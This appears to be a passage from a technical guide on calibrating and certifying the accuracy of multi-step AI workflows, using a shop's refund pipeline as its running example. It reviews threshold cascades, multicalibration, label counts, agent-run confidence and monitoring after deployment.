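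Cho and Sun tested the rule on Python programming problems with a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote ten programs in sequence for each problem. The rule used only the share of visible tests that each program passed, while a larger hidden set of tests determined whether the program was right. Rules that stopped when the score was high or had stopped changing often released wrong programs too early. Requiring strong evidence from a single program was often too strict. The rule based on accumulated evidence released fewer wrong programs early and still released solutions to many problems after several moderately good scores. No such rule can help if the checker's scores look the same on solvable and unsolvable tasks, because it would release answers equally often on both.

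## Calibrating and testing the whole workflow

A team can treat the workflow as one predictor and compare its final results with the correct outcomes, instead of predicting how errors in separate components will combine. This requires a record of every run. For the shop, the record holds the message and order details, the version of each component, every probability, the route, the number of attempts, the final decision and, once known, whether the refund was due.

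With enough records, the shop can fit a probability that a refund is due. A simple version adds the route to Platt scaling with two inputs:

new log-odds = a + b₁ × request log-odds + b₂ × policy log-odds + c × escalated,

where "escalated" is 1 if the case went to the stronger model and 0 otherwise. The shop then tests the result on runs that it did not use for the fit.

### What a test of the final result captures

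When the request and policy components both gave 0.9, the chance that a refund was due could be between 0.80 and 0.90. The shop can estimate this chance directly, without estimating the correlation between the components, by checking automatic refunds with these scores. If it checks 400 and finds that 344 were due, the chance is about 86%, with a 95% interval from 83% to 89%. This figure also includes the effects of gates, shared mistakes and retries, because the checked cases were subject to all of them.

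An end-to-end figure doesn't show which component caused an error, so component tests are still useful for finding faults. The figure also depends on outcomes that may arrive late or never. Suppose 4% of refunds are wrong, but only a quarter of those errors are reported within a month. If the shop counts every refund with no reported error as correct, last month's refunds will appear 99% correct. The shop should score only refunds old enough for their outcomes to be settled.

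Missing outcomes are harder to deal with. If the workflow rejects a valid claim, the customer may give up, and the shop never learns of the mistake. The shop can estimate how often this happens by reviewing a random sample of rejected claims. If it reviews 200 of 4,000 rejected claims and finds that 6 were valid, each of the 6 represents 20 valid claims, so the workflow rejected about 120 valid claims in total. With so few cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 45 to 255.

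The fit also goes out of date when anything in the workflow changes. A new model version, a reworded question or a different threshold can alter which cases take each route. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) makes the same point about statistical guarantees, which apply only to the configuration the team calibrated and only under its sampling assumptions.

### Setting several thresholds together

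Suppose the shop wants 95% of its automatic refunds to be right. If each component is right on 95% of the cases that pass both gates, both are right on at least 90% of them, which doesn't guarantee the target. Requiring 97.5% from each would guarantee it, but would be stricter than necessary if the components make mistakes on the same messages.

The shop can instead test pairs of thresholds by measuring how many of the refunds it pays are wrong. Suppose that with both thresholds at 0.95 it pays 90 refunds per 1,000 messages, 2 of them wrong. Lowering the request threshold to 0.80 adds 40 refunds, 2 of them wrong, for a total of 4 wrong out of 130 (3.1%). Lowering the policy threshold to 0.85 instead adds 30 refunds, 5 of them wrong, for a total of 7 wrong out of 120 (5.8%). Only the first change meets the target, because the policy component makes more of the mistakes.

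Testing many pairs of thresholds makes it more likely that a bad pair will pass by luck. Ten values for each threshold give 100 pairs. To keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5%, the shop could allow each pair only a 0.05% chance, and a pair would then need at least 149 accepted cases without an error. A single pair chosen in advance would need 59. The shop can avoid most of this increase by using a separate sample to order the pairs, then testing them in that order and stopping at the first failure, as Learn then Test does for one threshold.

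### Trust or Escalate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the thresholds of a whole cascade in this way. Their models judge which of two texts people would prefer, and a verdict is right if it matches the human label. The method has five steps:

1. Arrange the judges from cheapest to most expensive. The experiments used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo.
2. Choose a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. Divide that chance equally among the judges, which gives each about 3.3%.
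3. Collect labelled comparisons, and set the cheapest judge's threshold with a fixed-order test like Learn then Test.
4. Remove the comparisons that this judge accepts. Set the next judge's threshold on those that remain, and continue in the same way up the cascade.
5. In use, start each comparison with the cheapest judge and pass it on until some judge's confidence reaches its threshold. If none does, return no verdict.

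Step 4 handles the selection problem by setting each judge's threshold on the kind of case that judge will receive. Together, these thresholds give a guarantee for the whole cascade. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates on the cases they accept, so it can't exceed the worst of them. The chance that any of the three thresholds misses the target is at most 10% (3 × 3.3%), however the misses are related.

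The labelled comparisons must be random draws from the population on which the judges will work. Jung and colleagues also expect errors to become more common as a threshold falls. If they don't, a fixed-order test is still valid but may stop too early. The proof in *Trust or Escalate* does not resolve whether the same labels can be used both to set the threshold that selects the second judge's cases and to test that judge. A separate sample for each judge would avoid this problem but would need more labels.

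The table gives results for summaries of online posts and for replies from chat assistants, with 500 labelled comparisons and an acceptable failure chance of 10%. "Target met" is the share of 1,000 random splits of the data in which the accepted verdicts reached the target.

| Method | Summaries (90% target): coverage | Target met | Chat replies (85% target): coverage | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
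| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, point rule | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade, thresholds equal to the target | 64.6% | 0% | 79.7% | 0.3% |
| Cascade, thresholds set as above | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The point rule, which accepts the lowest threshold that meets the target in the sample, again failed about half the time. The tested cascade met its target about as often as guaranteed, with similar coverage, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the cascade's accepted verdicts on chat replies. High targets reduce coverage, though. With a 95% target on summaries, the cascade gave a verdict on only 28.9% of comparisons.

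Coverage depends on how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Jung and colleagues ask each judge the same question five times, each time with different examples of human choices, and average the probabilities. This lowered GPT-4's ECE from 0.196 to 0.039 on summaries. ECE still fell to 0.079 when the examples had random labels, so most of the gain probably came from averaging over several prompts, not from imitating people. Using five prompts made the cascade 2.8 times as expensive as asking GPT-4 once about every chat comparison. With one prompt, the cascade cost about two-thirds as much as GPT-4, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

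The researchers tested the cascade under distribution shift by calibrating it on chat replies from some assistants and testing it on replies from others. For targets from 75% to 90%, it still met the target in more than 90% of splits, although coverage at the 90% target fell from 48.1% to 31.8%. The shift was mild because they divided the assistants at random, so neither group was consistently newer or harder to judge. Brom's thresholds failed in most new languages, which is better evidence of the effect a larger shift can have.

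### Requiring calibration on every route

A threshold limits the share of wrong answers on a route, but the probabilities attached to those answers may still be wrong. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, requires

P(Y = 1 | stated probability = p, group g) = p

for every p and every group g on a chosen list. If the list includes the workflow's routes, this is the condition that repairs the routing problem. In the earlier example of the stronger model, a correction that satisfies the condition would change 0.9 to 0.7 on the escalation route.

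If the routes don't overlap, the shop can fit a separate correction for each. Route-aware calibration in *StartLux-Decision* divides the cases more finely, by the first model's confidence. Groups such as "escalated" and "first-time customer" overlap, so correcting one can worsen the other's calibration. A common procedure finds the group and predicted probability with the largest gap between prediction and observed frequency, moves those predictions towards the observed frequency, and repeats until every gap is small.

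A labelled case counts for every group it belongs to, so the number of labels needed need not grow in proportion to the number of groups. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can grow with the logarithm of the number of groups. The proof is for a weaker condition called step calibration, which limits the average error from all cases whose predicted probability is at or below each possible threshold, instead of checking each probability separately. Halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many labels, or four times as many if the predictor may choose its probabilities partly at random.

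The permitted error is larger for small groups:

permitted error = ε / √(group's share of cases).

With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.05 for a route that receives 4% of the cases and 0.10 for one that receives 1%. A rare escalation route therefore gets a weak guarantee unless the team collects extra labels for it.

### How many labels a guarantee takes

If a route's accuracy were exactly 95%, the chance of 59 random cases all being correct would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So if 59 random labelled cases contain no errors, we can say with 95% confidence that the route's accuracy is at least 95%. Tan gives a shortcut in which, if n cases contain no failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

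A workflow with eight routes needs 8 × 59 = 472 labelled cases to certify each route separately. This is a minimum, because a route that is right 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 cases without an error, and the chance that eight such routes all do so is below 1%. A plan that permits one error needs 93 cases per route, and one that permits two needs 124. The team has to choose the plan before looking at the labels.

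The 95% confidence also applies to each route by itself. For 95% confidence that all eight meet the target, each route needs 99 cases without an error, or 792 in total. The cases should come from each route separately, because a route that receives 2% of messages would supply only 59 of about 2,950 messages drawn at random.

Testing the workflow as a whole takes only 59 cases, but a good overall result can hide a bad route.

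### Failure rates that can be added

If three steps each fail in at most 5% of all runs, at least one of them fails in at most 15% of runs. This limit, called a union bound, holds however the failures depend on each other. If each step fails in exactly 5% of runs, the total is 15% when the failures never coincide, 14.3% when they are independent, and 5% when they always coincide. The bound is nearly exact for rare, independent failures.

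Each rate has to be a share of *all* runs. Suppose a fallback model fails on 5% of a general test set, but the workflow sends it only the hardest fifth of cases and it fails on 20% of those. Those failures make up 0.2 × 20% = 4% of all runs. Using 5% is safe here only because it happens to be higher than 4%. If the model failed on 40% of the escalated cases, the correct figure would be 8%.

Certifying each step separately takes more labels than testing the final result directly. To certify that a three-step workflow is right in 95% of runs, the shop could certify that each step fails in at most 1.67% of runs, dividing the 5% chance of a false certificate among the steps. Each step would need 244 cases without an error, for a total of 732 labels, compared with 59 for a direct test of the final result. The separate tests do show where failures occur, and if the shop replaces the last step,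 it can keep the results for the earlier ones.

### Fitting a confidence to a whole agent run

An agent can take too many different routes to test each one. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) instead use features of the whole run to estimate its probability of success. They calculate 48 features from the token probabilities, including how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its level at the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A logistic regression turns these into one probability. The version reported below drops features that contribute little.

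The data came from agents that wrote Python code to use tools such as web search, on eight benchmarks with up to 500 runs each. The tests used runs left out of the fitting. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled each run as a success or failure. Its labels matched those of human experts on 90% to 95% of a checked subset, so the fitted probabilities are partly calibrated to its labeling errors.

The table compares the method with the agent's stated confidence and with the average token probability in the agent's last step. Each cell gives the ECE, then the Brier score.

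| Confidence | SimpleQA | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.121 / 0.196 | 0.454 / 0.523 | 0.656 / 0.531 |
| Last step | 0.101 / 0.186 | 0.424 / 0.413 | 0.686 / 0.561 |
| Last step with temperature scaling | 0.071 / 0.178 | 0.139 / 0.258 | 0.436 / 0.278 |
| Fitted to the whole run | 0.068 / 0.140 | 0.102 / 0.213 | 0.031 / 0.090 |

On SimpleQA, temperature scaling calibrated the last step's confidence almost as well as the method that used the whole run, but that method's better Brier score shows that the whole run contains more information about success. The large improvement on Humanity's Last Exam is less impressive because the scores in the table imply that the agent was right about 10% of the time, and always forecasting 10% would also give a Brier score of about 0.09. Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it, so Platt scaling would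 have been a fairer comparison.

Zhang and colleagues also applied a model fitted on one benchmark to others. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a successful run gets a higher probability than a failed one.

| Fitted on | Tested on | ECE | ECE if fitted on the test benchmark | Ranking | Ranking if fitted on the test benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 73.2% | 72.9% |
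| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 62.9% | 70.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 64.5% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the ranking carried over perfectly, but the probabilities were far too high. A small labelled sample from the new task might therefore be enough to correct their level without refitting all the features.

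A model fitted on seven benchmarks and tested on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, had an ECE of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a model fitted on GAIA itself. Zhang and colleagues present the first model as a step towards a universal calibrator, but its Brier score was 0.245, worse than the 0.233 from fitting on GAIA and barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

Simpler scores for whole runs are no more dependable. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested several on five models and four sets of tool-use tasks, and none was reliable across all of them. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom support, the probability of the first action ranked a successful run above a failed one 23% of the time, while the average probability across all actions did so 73% of the time. The samples were small, but a team can't assume that a way of combining steps that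 works for one agent will work for another. Repeating the whole run three more times and comparing the results often worked best, but this quadruples the number of runs, and a workflow that pays refunds could be repeated only in a simulation.

### Predicting accuracy from measured transitions

A team choosing among many possible workflows may not be able to test each one. *Atlas* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) predicts a workflow's average accuracy from measurements of neighbouring stages. It sorts each stage's outputs into four quality levels, measures how often an output at one level leads to each level at the next stage, and chains these frequencies together.

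Suppose a search stage finds good evidence for 80% of questions. Reader A answers correctly 90% of the time with good evidence and 30% with poor evidence, so the workflow's accuracy is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%.

Reader B is right 85% of the time with good evidence and 60% with poor evidence, or 80% overall. If the team had tested both readers only on good evidence and multiplied their accuracy by 0.8, the share of cases with good evidence, it would have predicted 72% for A and 68% for B and wrongly chosen A.

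Gravara and colleagues tested this on four question-answering workflows with 60 to 216 combinations of models and settings. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured accuracy, where 1 means a perfect ranking. The improved product uses stage accuracies measured within the workflow where possible.

| Workflow | Product of separate accuracies | Improved product | Atlas | Average error of Atlas |
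|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, rerank, answer | 0.295 | 0.555 | 0.947 | 0.036 |
| With a router | 0.186 | 0.425 | 0.921 | 0.098 |
| With a revision loop | −0.372 | 0.619 | 0.783 | 0.069 |
| With both | 0.068 | 0.294 | 0.882 | 0.076 |

Atlas works well for choosing between designs, but its average error of 4 to 10 points is too large to certify that a workflow meets a 95% target. It also predicts the average quality of a workflow's answers, not the chance that a particular answer is right.

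Atlas's assumption that the next level depends only on the current one does not hold in loops. Atlas applies the same measured transition in every round, so the stages before the loop have less and less effect on its predictions. Among workflows that differed only in those stages, the predicted accuracies varied by 0.29 after one round and by at most 0.03 after three or more, but the measured accuracies still varied by up to 0.36.

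### Choosing an approach

| Approach | Labels | Result | If the data change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability fitted to whole runs | Up to 500 runs per benchmark in Zhang and colleagues' tests | A probability for each run, without a guarantee | The level can be badly wrong even if the ranking holds |
| Thresholds set as in *Trust or Escalate* | 500 in the main tests | An error limit for accepted answers, with stated confidence | The guarantee no longer applies, though it survived a mild shift |
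| Multicalibration by route | Can grow with the logarithm of the number of groups | A limit on calibration error for each group, looser for small ones | Tolerates changes in the groups' shares, but not in accuracy within a group |
| Certificates added across steps | 732 for three steps and a 95% target | A limit on failed runs under any dependence | Fails if a step's failure rate rises |
| Atlas | 200 sample questions, run through each pair of stages | An accuracy estimate for each design, without a guarantee | The team must measure the transitions again |

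Atlas can first narrow down the possible designs. The team can then fit probabilities for the chosen workflow and use fresh labels to set its thresholds. For a workflow like the shop's, with few routes and costly mistakes, certifying each route is probably the best use of limited labels.

### What to monitor after deployment

The shop can watch for some warning signs without labels by tracking the share of messages on each route, the scores at each gate and the number of attempts. If escalations rise from 20% to 35% of messages in a week, either the messages or a component has changed. But accuracy can change even when these figures are steady, because a concept shift can change the right answers without changing the scores or routes.

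The shop therefore also needs to check a random sample of final decisions from every route, including rejected claims. Suppose it checks 100 automatic refunds a week and investigates when it finds seven or more errors. If accuracy is 97%, it will have a false alarm in 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. If accuracy falls to 92%, it has a 70% chance of noticing in the first week and a 91% chance within two. The shop can use the same sample to check whether the probabilities are still calibrated, by comparing the average final probability with the share of decisions that were right.

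A provider can also update a hosted model without changing anything that the shop sees. The shop can detect such an update by rerunning a fixed set of stored cases on a schedule, if the answers change more than they usually do between identical runs. When a route fails any of these checks, the shop can send that route's cases to employees until it has refitted the probabilities, using the employees' decisions as labels.
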